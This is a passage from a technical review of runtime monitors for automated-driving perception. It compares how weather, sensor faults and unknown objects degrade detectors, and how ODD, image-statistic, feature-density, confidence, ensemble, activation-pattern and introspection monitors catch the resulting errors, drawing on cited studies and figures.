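| Buses | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% |
| Trucks | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% |

The averages are misleading because they give each class equal weight. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people, but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. For cars and people alone, the average score falls by 27% at night, half the drop across all classes. In fog, the score for people falls by 10%, but higher scores for buses and trucks mask this in the average. The clear images also come from a different dataset than the bad-weather ones, so some of each change may be due to different streets and cameras.

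Brophy and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing rainy and dry daytime images within BDD100K. Rain made almost no difference. The AP of the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 0.39 to 0.38, and that of YOLOv8m rose from 0.311 to 0.313. The largest loss was 12.5%, for another detector, RTMDet, on large objects. Rain dulled colours but also removed background detail, which may have made medium-sized objects easier to pick out. The result is good evidence about ordinary wet days but weak evidence about downpours, because the dataset's "rain" label does not record intensity.

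*Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) reports a case at the other extreme. It tested a camera-based model that had seen no fog or light snow in training. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow. Its hallucination rate was above 90%, so most of what it reported was not there. Models that used radar instead stayed above 0.44 on F1. A monitor that only recognised fog would treat this case the same as the harmless fog in ACDC.

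### Lidar and radar in real bad weather

The K-Radar dataset has 35,000 frames of lidar, radar and camera data recorded on the same drives. *RADE-Net* (2026) uses it to compare how well detectors place a 3D box around each car. The table shows AP out of 100, with the change from normal weather in brackets.

| Sensor and detector | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
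| Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | 81.8 | 48.8 (−40%) | 47.1 (−42%) | 46.9 (−43%) | 37.2 (−55%) |
| Camera and lidar (MixedFusion) | 84.5 | 53.3 (−37%) | 55.3 (−35%) | 49.6 (−41%) | 44.9 (−47%) |
| Radar (RADE-Net) | 60.7 | 85.4 (+41%) | 55.4 (−9%) | 63.6 (+5%) | 67.6 (+11%) |

*RADE-Net* attributes radar's higher score in fog to differences in how many cars the recordings contain and how far away they are, not to the fog itself. The same differences affect the lidar scores, so none of these changes is purely an effect of weather. If the cars in the fog recordings were easier to detect, the 40% drop understates how much fog degrades lidar.

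The radar scores are also for cars only. When trained on several kinds of road user, the radar detector reached an AP of 57 for cars and 5 for pedestrians. Pedestrians reflect little radar energy, the echoes of larger objects can mask them, and the dataset contains few of them. Radar therefore helps most with vehicles, and a second channel that uses only radar would be a poor check for missed pedestrians.

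### What sensor fusion changes

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors before or during detection, so one sensor can make up for another. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested this with BEVFusion, a detector that can use a camera, lidar or both. They blurred parts of the camera images with patterns from real dirty lenses and simulated bad weather for the lidar by deleting points at random.

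| Sensors in use | Degradation | AP before | AP after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirty lens | 35.6 | 20.9 | 41% |
| Lidar | 60% of points deleted | 64.7 | 56.9 | 12% |
| Lidar | 90% of points deleted | 64.7 | 34.1 | 47% |
| Both | Dirty lens only | 68.5 | 65.7 | 4% |
| Both | 90% of lidar points deleted only | 68.5 | 50.1 | 27% |

Fusion softened every loss, but Kumar and colleagues always left one of the two sensors clean. Real weather often doesn't.

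*RAF* (2026) divides the K-Radar recordings by how much of the camera image the weather hides. L4DR, a detector that uses only lidar and radar, had an average precision (AP) of 77.0 where the image was clear and 59.0 where snow, rain or fog hid all of it. A similar detector, 3D-LRF, fell from 68.8 to 38.8. Neither detector uses the camera, so the weather that obscured the image probably degraded the other sensors too, although differences between the scenes may also have contributed to the drops.

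Adding a camera to L4DR raised its AP from 77.0 to 81.5 in the clear recordings but lowered it from 59.0 to 55.6 in the blocked ones, where the camera was useless. *RAF* proposes a method that estimates how reliable each part of the image is and gives the unreliable parts less weight. This restored the AP in the blocked recordings to 59.0 and kept most of the gain in the clear ones. Extra sensors can also do harm in mild conditions. In light artificial fog, *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels* (2025) found no benefit from adding radar to a camera that still worked well, and the coarser radar data sometimes introduced false detections.

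Different conditions degrade different combinations of sensors. Darkness and low sun mainly affect the camera, so lidar and radar can compensate. Fog affects the camera and lidar but has little effect on radar. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) reports an average precision of 33 in simulated fog for a system that combined lidar and camera data, and 65 for the best radar-camera version. Snow and sleet cause more trouble across all three sensors. Mud or ice on the front of a vehicle can also impair all three, since dirt on a radar's cover weakens its signal.

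### How well artificial corruptions predict real weather

Test sets recorded in real bad weather are often small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images (*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Researchers therefore often degrade clear recordings artificially. The KITTI-C benchmark, used in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), applies 27 kinds of corruption to camera and lidar data, at five levels of severity.

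Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether a model's score on artificial corruptions predicts its score in real weather. They used segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Each network learned from the same street dataset and then faced 15 artificial corruptions at medium severity and the real ACDC images. Across networks, the correlation between the average artificial score and the real score was 0.76. For individual conditions it varied widely:

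- Artificial snow and real snow: 0.87
- Artificial fog and real fog: 0.35
- Artificial brightness changes and real night: 0.27

A frost overlay predicted performance in real fog (0.68) better than artificial fog did. One likely reason is that the fog in such benchmarks is an image filter, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes this difference. Deleting lidar points at random has a similar flaw, because it removes points from near and distant objects at the same rate and adds no false points.

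Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. That is reasonable for choosing between networks, at least outside fog and darkness, because networks that do well under artificial corruptions tend to do well in real conditions. But this correlation doesn't show that scores drop by the same amount in both, so an error rate measured under artificial snow is not an estimate of the error rate in real snow.

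Even physical tests can misstate how severe conditions are. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports that at one outdoor rain facility, a nominal 50 millimetres an hour averaged only about 31.

### Errors in good conditions

Weather and sensor faults are only one source of misperceptions. Ferreira and colleagues classify the inputs that can cause errors during driving, which they call runtime threats:

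- *Errors on ordinary data.* The scene resembles the training data, but the model is still wrong. It might miss a person half hidden behind a parked van on a clear day.
- *Novel objects.* The model has no category for the object, as with the dog on the road. No answer it can give is correct, so the fallback cannot rely on getting a better one from it.
- *Changed appearance.* Familiar objects look different because of fog, darkness or a failing camera.
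- *Changed meaning.* The image is sharp, but a familiar object has unusual features or is in an unusual position, like an overturned truck. Correcting the image or switching to a backup sensor, which may help in fog, doesn't help here.
- *Deliberate manipulation.* Someone alters the input or the scene to make the model fail.

The weather benchmarks test only changes in appearance. Errors may well be more numerous on ordinary data, because most driving takes place in ordinary conditions. In the test by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m missed 45% of the labelled people in clear daytime images and 64% at night. Many of these misses were probably harmless, since the labels include small and distant people, and Brophy and colleagues report that about half the objects in BDD100K are partly hidden.

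Suppose a car with this detector encounters 1,000 people, 200 of them at night and 800 in clear daylight. It would miss about 128 at night and 358 by day. A monitor that recognised darkness perfectly and raised an alarm all night would flag only 26% of the missed people, compared with 20% for one that raised alarms at random for a fifth of the encounters. Recognising a condition is far more useful when the detector fails almost completely in it, as that camera model did in fog.

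The detector's own confidence scores may not reveal the problem either. Mahin and colleagues compared confidence scores with the share of detections that were correct. For YOLO11m, the average gap was 0.021 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, so its scores were, if anything, slightly more accurate at night. But this measure covers only the objects a detector reports, so it excludes the people YOLO11m missed.

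Tests of production cars show that visibility to humans is a poor predictor of detection by machines. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. These strips help human drivers recognise a moving person.

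The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials, but results varied widely by model. The Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one trial, when the mannequin wore the strips. The Honda CR-V never slowed when the mannequin wore the strips or the reflective jacket. On low beams with no street lighting, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by 30% when the mannequin wore plain black, but did not slow at all when the researchers added the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a human form.

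The study was small, with at most three trials per combination of conditions and no statistical tests. It also observed each car only from the outside, so it cannot show whether the detector missed the mannequin or a later stage decided not to brake. Tests by the motoring organisation AAA, reported in AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, also found that high-visibility clothing had mixed effects at night, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. In the same tests, systems avoided 60% of night-time collisions in 2025, up from none in 2019.

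In the IIHS study, neither the Honda nor the Mazda braked for a mannequin in reflective strips, even at the brightest crosswalk, which was lit to 20 lux. A monitor that checked only the light level would have rated that crosswalk the best of the three lighting conditions.

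## Recorded-data tests of monitors that check operating conditions and inputs

Some monitors check only the scene or the image, not the perception component's output. A very simple example is a light meter that checks whether a crosswalk is well lit. Because these monitors don't use the component's output, they can raise an alarm before it has run, but they have no direct evidence of whether that output is right.

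### Checking conditions against a written list

An ODD monitor follows a fixed procedure:

1. Engineers write the ODD as limits on things the vehicle can measure, such as rain rate, visibility, brightness, contrast and location.
2. During the drive, the vehicle reads each quantity from a sensor or a map.
3. The monitor compares every reading with its limit and raises an alarm if any reading is outside.

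*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and switch off some functions before normal driving becomes unsafe, without necessarily stopping the vehicle.

The list of operating conditions is a weak point because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, nobody can write down every driving situation. Engineers list categories instead, usually as a tree in which broad headings such as weather and road infrastructure branch into specific features. A rain sensor can check one of these features, but no simple sensor can detect roadworks. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) therefore uses vision-language models, which can describe images in words, to identify such features in driving scenes. A monitor can then check more of the list, but it relies on another machine-learning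 model that can be wrong. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead learns a readable list of suitable conditions from data on which a detector was reliable.

Dario and colleagues measured what an ODD monitor adds in their aircraft test. Their monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with six limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. On 2,212 synthetic test images, the runway detector was wrong 20.2% of the time. The monitor had a safety gain (SG) of 0.046 and an availability cost (AC) of 0.159, so it caught 23% of the errors and flagged 20% of the correct outputs, which is only slightly better than random alarms would have done.

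Part of the problem was that the dataset had no weather records, which left the monitor unable to check the written ODD's other requirements, clear daylight and no fog. When the researchers added artificial fog, the position data stayed the same, so the monitor could not react. A monitor with a visibility sensor would do better in fog, but it would still miss every error that happens within the ODD's limits.

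### Measuring the image itself

Bad weather and camera faults change simple image statistics. A second monitor by Dario and colleagues uses four of them: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The researchers computed these for all training images, fitted a curve to each distribution and marked off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor flags a new image if any of its four values is in an extreme range. The table shows their results converted to rates.

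| Test images | Detector wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% |

In every row, the monitor flags wrong and correct outputs at similar rates, so within any one of these conditions it does about as well as random alarms. It detects the condition itself, which is useful in heavy noise, where four outputs in five are wrong. In dense fog, it rejects many correct outputs, because it flags 95% of the images although the detector is right on 71% of them.

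The measured performance of such a monitor therefore depends largely on the mix of test images. On the unaltered images, it catches 20% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 19%. When an equal number of heavily noisy images is added, the same monitor with the same detector catches 84% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 34%. Dario and colleagues accept the large loss of availability on corrupted images because such corruption is rare. That reasoning applies better to a failing camera than to fog, which is common in winter in many places.

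Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, combined twelve image properties, including sharpness and contrast, into one score using a normalising flow trained on the BDD100K driving images. A flow is a reversible neural network that maps a complicated distribution to a standard bell curve, so that the likelihood of a new combination of values can be calculated. They then altered five images with darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a rolling-shutter fault, at ten strengths each. The likelihood fell for all six, though at very different rates. When they replaced the twelve properties with features from an image classifier, the monitor could not reliably detect any of the six. Classifiers are trained to recognise content, so their features may retain little information about image quality.

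Their fallback is unusual. The vehicle keeps using the camera, but the detector's confidence threshold changes with the image:

threshold(x) = ½ + ½ tanh(α(L(x) − τ))

L(x) is the log-likelihood of the image's properties, τ is roughly its median over the training images, and α sets how sharply the threshold changes. A poor image gets a threshold near 0, so the detector reports even objects with low scores. The threshold can be lowered somewhat on poor images because, at a fixed threshold of 0.7, the detector's reports on them were mostly correct. However, the formula also raises the threshold above 0.5 for every image with above-median likelihood. The detector could then fail to report a half-hidden pedestrian with a middling score in an ordinary image.

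*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes another limitation of whole-image statistics. A small local fault can cover a pedestrian or a stop sign and leave these statistics almost unchanged, whereas a uniformly degraded image may still be good enough for detection.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Developers train it on the same images as the driving model. On the road, it rebuilds each camera frame, and the monitor averages the squared difference between the n original pixel values xᵢ and the rebuilt values zᵢ:

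E = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − zᵢ)²

*MarMot* (2023) describes SelfOracle, an early autoencoder-based monitor that raises an alarm if the reconstruction error, E, exceeds a limit set from ordinary driving. In this account, the assumption is that the autoencoder copies familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, and that the driving model is unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) first tested SelfOracle on simulated tracks with added anomalies. Warning signs appeared in the images up to 60 frames, or about 6 seconds, before the car misbehaved. SelfOracle was also more accurate than DeepRoad, an older input checker, and needed much less computation. *DeepGuard* (2021) applied SelfOracle's error measure to a model that learned steering from recorded human driving.

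These driving models computed steering directly from images, so the results provide little evidence about missed objects. The averaging in E is a particular problem for detecting missed objects. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high fills about 0.1% of a 1280 by 720 image, so even a very bad copy of that person barely changes E.

### Distance and density in a feature space

Later monitors mostly compare features instead of pixels. Features are the numbers that a neural network computes from an image on the way to its answer. The monitor stores a summary of the features of the training images, computes the same features for each new image, and raises an alarm if they are too far from the summary. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

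d²(x) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the new image's feature vector, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance of the training features. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested this approach on street scenes. They used four vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad image collections, to extract features from the Cityscapes dataset, and modelled those features in five ways. The simplest measured the angle between a new feature vector and the average one. The most elaborate used a normalising flow to estimate density, meaning how common such features were in training. The study then tested how well the monitors separated ordinary street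 images from ones with fog or unexpected objects on the road.

Density estimates on foundation-model features outperformed existing methods. A segmentation network was also more accurate when the flagged images were discarded, so the scores were somewhat related to its errors. Setting the alarm threshold still required a few examples of unfamiliar images.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports another density-based test on driving data. Light fog was hard to detect, and detection improved as fog did more harm to perception. The fog that such a monitor misses therefore tends to be the least harmful, but perception can still make errors in light fog without the monitor detecting the fog.

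Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the approach has a deeper flaw, because a network learns features that separate its own classes, and these need not separate known things from unknown ones. When they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, it computed similar features for dogs and cats. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one.

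Even where useful features exist, the monitor has to find them among many irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best selection for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for other kinds. Detection improves slowly with model size. With the largest model tested, more than 5% of the error remained on a difficult set of images because familiar and unfamiliar features overlapped.

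Density has a related problem, because it measures how common an image is among familiar ones, whereas the right decision depends on whether another source is more likely to have produced it. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2. An accurate density model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found a case in which making the density model less accurate steadily improved detection. Most of their tests used general photographs, so the figures don't transfer to roads, but choosing features for unforeseen hazards is difficult there too.

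### Learning from deliberately degraded images

A monitor can also learn directly how much a given degradation harms a particular model. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a network that reads German speed-limit signs, in seven steps:

1. They identified what could degrade the images, and chose haze and blur.
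2. They applied five strengths of each, in every combination, to 4,110 sign images. This produced 25 degraded datasets with 102,750 images in total.
3. They measured the sign reader's accuracy on each dataset. On the original images it was 98%.
4. They labelled each dataset by that accuracy. Above 70% the car may drive normally, between 40% and 70% it must limit its speed, and below 40% it must hand over or stop. The three groups contained 15, 7 and 3 datasets.
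5. They shuffled the images and set aside a fifth for testing.
6. They trained a second neural network to predict the label from the image alone.
7. They tested it, and it chose the right label for 92% of the images.

The 92% is less impressive than it looks. A monitor that always answered "drive normally" would score 60%, because 15 of the 25 datasets have that label. The researchers also shuffled the images before dividing them, so versions of the same photograph could end up in both the training and test sets.

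A more basic limitation is that each label describes a whole dataset rather than an individual image. If the sign reader is right on 75% of the images in a dataset, they all count as safe, including the quarter it misreads. A monitor that predicted these labels perfectly would therefore raise no alarm for any error in the 15 "normal" datasets. Its predictions of risk in a given condition may be enough for choosing a speed, but not for catching a particular misread sign.

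The artificial haze mixes every pixel with the same amount of grey, which is reasonable for a close-up of one sign but not for a full street scene. The fog filters in weather benchmarks have the same limitation. Vardal and colleagues call their study a demonstration and say that accounting for real conditions requires more factors.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) trains on degraded images without measuring the detector's accuracy on them. It adds a small network to the detector and trains that network to place images with the same degradation close together, whatever they show. The method separated clean from degraded images well across several detectors, and also worked on real weather. Unlike Vardal and colleagues' method, which predicted how badly the model would do, it recognises only that an image is degraded, and the detector may or may not still perform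 well on such an image.

### Unusual inputs or wrong outputs

Researchers score these monitors by counting either the unusual inputs or the wrong outputs they flag. Guerin and colleagues compared these scoring methods by testing two monitors on a small image classifier, using 10,000 pictures with altered brightness from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Both monitors used an isolation forest, an algorithm that rates a point as unusual if a few random cuts separate it from the others. One monitor applied it to the classifier's features, and the other to an autoencoder's compressed representation of the image rather than to its reconstruction error.

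Scored on the classifier's errors, the results were:

| Monitor | SG | AC | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier features | 0.074 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The autoencoder monitor had by far the higher safety gain (SG), at 0.184, but it flagged about half of all pictures. Random alarms at that rate would have reached an SG of 0.158, so only a small part of the monitor's gain comes from telling right answers from wrong ones. When the monitors were scored on unusual inputs, the autoencoder monitor again had a much higher safety gain, because its features were better at revealing changed brightness. This second score does not involve the classifier, so it would stay the same if engineers replaced the classifier with a much worse one.

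In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues argue that only the error score matters for safety. They first point out that no clear boundary separates usual from unusual inputs. In a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, even ordinary test images fall outside the range that the training images span, so every researcher has to decide what counts as unusual. Their simulation also showed that a monitor that always drew the boundary correctly would still miss errors. Scoring monitors on how well they detect unusual inputs would be an acceptable substitute if errors were hard to count, but researchers with labelled data can count them directly.

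They also showed that the choice of score changes which monitor looks best. They compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar dataset. Outside-the-Box, which flags features beyond the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unusual inputs. Training it without the images that the classifier got wrong raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

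Other papers take a similar approach. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) define the inputs to detect in terms of the deployed model, regardless of what caused the change. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) chooses alarm thresholds to detect wrong outputs. The older definition was already less rigid than its critics sometimes suggest, since the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) allows it to cover inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

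One good reply to Guérin and colleagues is that researchers can count errors only on inputs that somebody has collected and labelled. A test set contains no errors from kinds of scene the detector has never faced, and a monitor tuned on known errors may not react to new ones. Dario and colleagues make this precautionary argument and have some evidence for it. Under medium noise, a monitor that used the detector's internal features caught only 6% of the errors, while the image-property monitor caught all of them by rejecting every image. Since 60% of the outputs were wrong, rejecting every image may be the right decision.

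The two sides disagree more about how to score monitors than about the monitors themselves. Guérin and colleagues want the test data to include unusual inputs, and Ferreira and colleagues say it should include every threat found in a safety analysis. Counting errors is the better score wherever labels exist. An input monitor is still a sensible precaution against untested inputs if its alarms don't disrupt driving too much, but its benefit against such inputs has not been measured. A good result on one kind of unusual input is weak evidence about another. *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for comparing monitors, showed that tuning a monitor for one kind affects how well it detects others.

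### Unknown objects on the road

An object detector may report nothing for an unknown object, because it learns to treat everything outside its classes as background. Many OOD methods for detectors score each reported box, so they cannot flag an object that has no box. Image classifiers do not have this problem because they always give an answer that a monitor can check.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard benchmark hid this problem for years. The benchmark runs a detector on images that supposedly contain none of its known classes, counts every detection as wrong, and measures how well a monitor separates these detections from ones on ordinary images. The paper found that the images did contain known classes, including people. With a detector trained on BDD100K, 59% of the images in one test set produced no detections, so the published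 scores covered only the other 41% and did not penalize a detector for missing every unknown object in an image.

The corrected benchmark counts overlooked objects. Detectors located unknown objects more easily when the objects resembled a known class than when they were very different, but they also mistook the similar objects for that class more often.

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) trained the detector itself to recognize "unknown object" as an extra class. They made the training images by using an image generator to add unusual objects, such as animals and household items, to street scenes. A second model checked the results and drew boxes around the objects. The table shows the share of real unknown objects that each method found.

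| Method | RoadObstacle | LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector, counting any box as a find | 26% | 29% | 61% |
| VOS, an older OOD method | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| Extra "unknown" class | 85% | 65% | 57% |

This is a large improvement on the first two datasets, with a small loss of accuracy on known objects. Li and colleagues had warned that an extra class works only if the training examples resemble what the system later encounters, and the results fit that warning. The method did best on small obstacles on the road, which were much like the painted ones. It did worse on RoadAnomaly, which contains web photographs of scenes such as a flock of sheep.

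On RoadObstacle, the method found 474 real objects but also made 471 detections that matched no real object. On ordinary roads, where obstacles are much rarer than in this test set, a larger share of its detections would be false.

### What a recording leaves out

Replaying recorded images gives every monitor the same labeled frames, which makes comparisons repeatable. The labels let researchers count missed errors, which nobody can do reliably on a live drive without them. Researchers can also add faults that would be dangerous to create on a road.

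The number of frames can overstate the amount of evidence. Weather lasts for minutes, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out, so ten minutes of fog at 10 frames per second gives 6,000 frames but only one fog bank. One remedy is to calibrate a system separately for each kind of weather, which requires only a weather label for each image. According to the same paper, nobody had yet calibrated an object detector's confidence threshold this way for bad weather.

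The monitor's alarms also do not change the speed of the car in a recording. The recording therefore cannot show whether slowing down would have given the detector a clearer view, or whether a driver behind would have reacted in time. After the first alarm, a car that responded to the monitor would have been in a different place, and its camera would have recorded different images.

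## Recorded-data tests of monitors that check the network and its outputs

A detector can miss a cyclist even when the camera image is sharp, familiar and well lit. Monitors that check only the conditions or the input cannot detect this error. Other monitors check the detector's confidence scores, internal activations or final bounding boxes while it runs.

### Confidence and uncertainty

The cheapest monitor uses scores that the detector computes anyway. The network's last layer gives each class i a raw score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into confidence scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

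sᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The monitor raises an alarm if the highest score is too low. Because networks are often overconfident, developers usually calibrate the scores first. One method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a constant T, chosen on labelled data so that, for example, about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. To measure how well this worked, researchers sort the detections into bins by score and compare each bin's average score s_b with its share of correct detections π_b. If w_b is the bin's share of all detections, then

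calibration error = Σ w_b |s_b − π_b|

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured this error on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short recorded drives, and found 8.6% for a camera detector and 15.5% for a lidar detector. Fitting a separate correction curve for each class reduced it to 3.0% and 1.9%. On artificially corrupted data, the same curves left errors of 7.4% and 7.1%. Also accounting for how familiar each detection's features were lowered these only slightly, to 7.2% and 6.9%. Calibrated scores are useful because the cost-based alarm threshold needs a probability of error, but they are least accurate when conditions change.

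A class score also doesn't show whether the box is in the right place. A *deep ensemble* runs several networks trained from different random starting points and uses the disagreement between their boxes as a measure of uncertainty. *Dropout sampling* needs only one network. Dropout, which switches off random neurons, is normally used only in training. The monitor leaves it on during the drive, processes the same image several times and measures how much the boxes vary.

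The extra passes take time. In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) timed the decoder, the last part of their detector, on a workstation graphics card. One pass took 10.7 milliseconds, an ensemble of five took 53.4, and five dropout samples processed in parallel took 18.4. On street scenes, the ensemble reduced the calibration error from 11.8% to 9.8%, and dropout reduced it to 10.9%. In synthetic fog, the ensemble reduced the error from 17.1% to 12.1%, and dropout reduced it to 14.6%.

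Beemelmanns and colleagues found no such benefit on nuScenes. Their ensemble of six was less accurate than a single network and had slightly higher calibration errors. They blame the step that groups the networks' boxes by object, which merged neighbouring small objects such as traffic cones. Ensembles therefore need testing on scenes as crowded as those the car will drive in.

Uncertainty is a good sign of a ghost object. In *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), uncertainty scores on 1,484 test images were 4 to 11 times as high for ghost objects as for correct detections. Turning this difference into a dependable filter is harder, as Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found with ensembles of four lidar networks. They kept a detection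 only if at least three networks proposed it, and gave it two uncertainty scores:

u_s = 1 − (average overlap between the networks' boxes)

u_e = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)/4

Overlap is the volume two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together, and a network that proposes no box contributes a score of 0 to the second formula. Patel and Jung then looked for thresholds at which, on average, at most 1% of the accepted detections in a frame were wrong. They chose each threshold in one condition and tested it in another. Every threshold shown to meet the limit in the second condition rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. The planner never receives rejected detections, so this filter would remove ghost objects but also cause the planner to miss real cars.

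When a looser threshold was chosen in clear weather, 9% of the detections it accepted were wrong in clear weather and 17% in rain. The uncertainty score separated right from wrong detections equally well in both conditions, so the usual measure of a monitor's quality did not reveal the increase. These results treat every frame as independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to determine whether any threshold met the 1% limit. By their formula, a test would need at least 368 independent recordings per condition, even if none contained a wrong accepted detection, and they had at most 12 in rain.

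All these methods miss objects that the detector never proposes, because those objects receive no score. On nuScenes, the ensemble's detections matched only 40% of the labelled cars. Many of the unmatched cars were probably distant or hidden, and the networks had received only half the usual training.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a monitor that flagged a frame if its highest confidence score was low. The monitor's AUROC for missed objects was 0.436, worse than chance (0.5), likely because crowded frames contain more objects to miss and more chances of a high score. Averaging the score over four frames did not help.

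### Stored activation patterns

A monitor can also check whether a network reaches its answer in a familiar way. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, introduced a simple version for image classifiers:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each of these images, record which neurons in a late layer are active, as a string of ones and zeros.
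3. For each class, store all the strings that occurred, plus every string that differs from one of them in at most γ positions.
4. During the drive, compute the string for each new image, and raise an alarm if it is not in the set for the class the network chose.

The driving test used a network that reads German traffic signs. The monitor covered only the stop sign and 21 of the 84 neurons in one layer.

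| γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network misread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9% | 10% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 41% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 55% |

Raising γ from 0 to 3 removed 93% of the false alarms, and the monitor missed only a quarter of the errors it had caught at γ = 0. The right setting depends on the network. On handwritten digits, raising γ from 0 to 2 removed a similar share of false alarms, but the monitor missed more than three quarters of the errors it had caught at γ = 0.

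The check is fast because Cheng and colleagues stored the strings in a compact structure whose lookup time grows at most linearly with the number of neurons, though in practice the structure can handle only about 200 neurons. An alarm proves that the string lies outside the stored set, but not that the answer is wrong. The monitor also misses any wrong answer whose string is in the set.

Later monitors store the range of values each neuron takes rather than only whether it is on or off. The review *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) found that researchers had still applied such techniques mainly to classification and rarely adapted them to object detection. Adapting them is not straightforward. The version that Dario and colleagues used for runways groups the features of correctly detected boxes from the training images and stores the range of values in each group. These features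 belong to reported boxes, so the check has little to examine when the detector reports no runway.

### Networks that learn to predict failures

*Introspection* replaces the stored patterns with a second, smaller network. Developers run the trained detector on labelled images, mark the frames where it missed something, and train the second network to predict those marks from the detector's internal features. An early example by Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), used a traffic-sign detector's own features to find places where it had overlooked a sign. Introspection can work on objects the detector doesn't report because they may still leave traces in its features.

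Yatbaz and colleagues tested a recent lidar version on nuScenes. They reduced each channel of the detector's features to five numbers (the mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles) and gave a small network the values from the last four frames, which span 1.5 seconds. A frame counted as wrong if the detector missed a road user up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres. This happened in 15% of the 6,019 test frames. The best version had an AUROC of 0.704, and its false-alarm rate rose steeply with the share of errors it had to catch:

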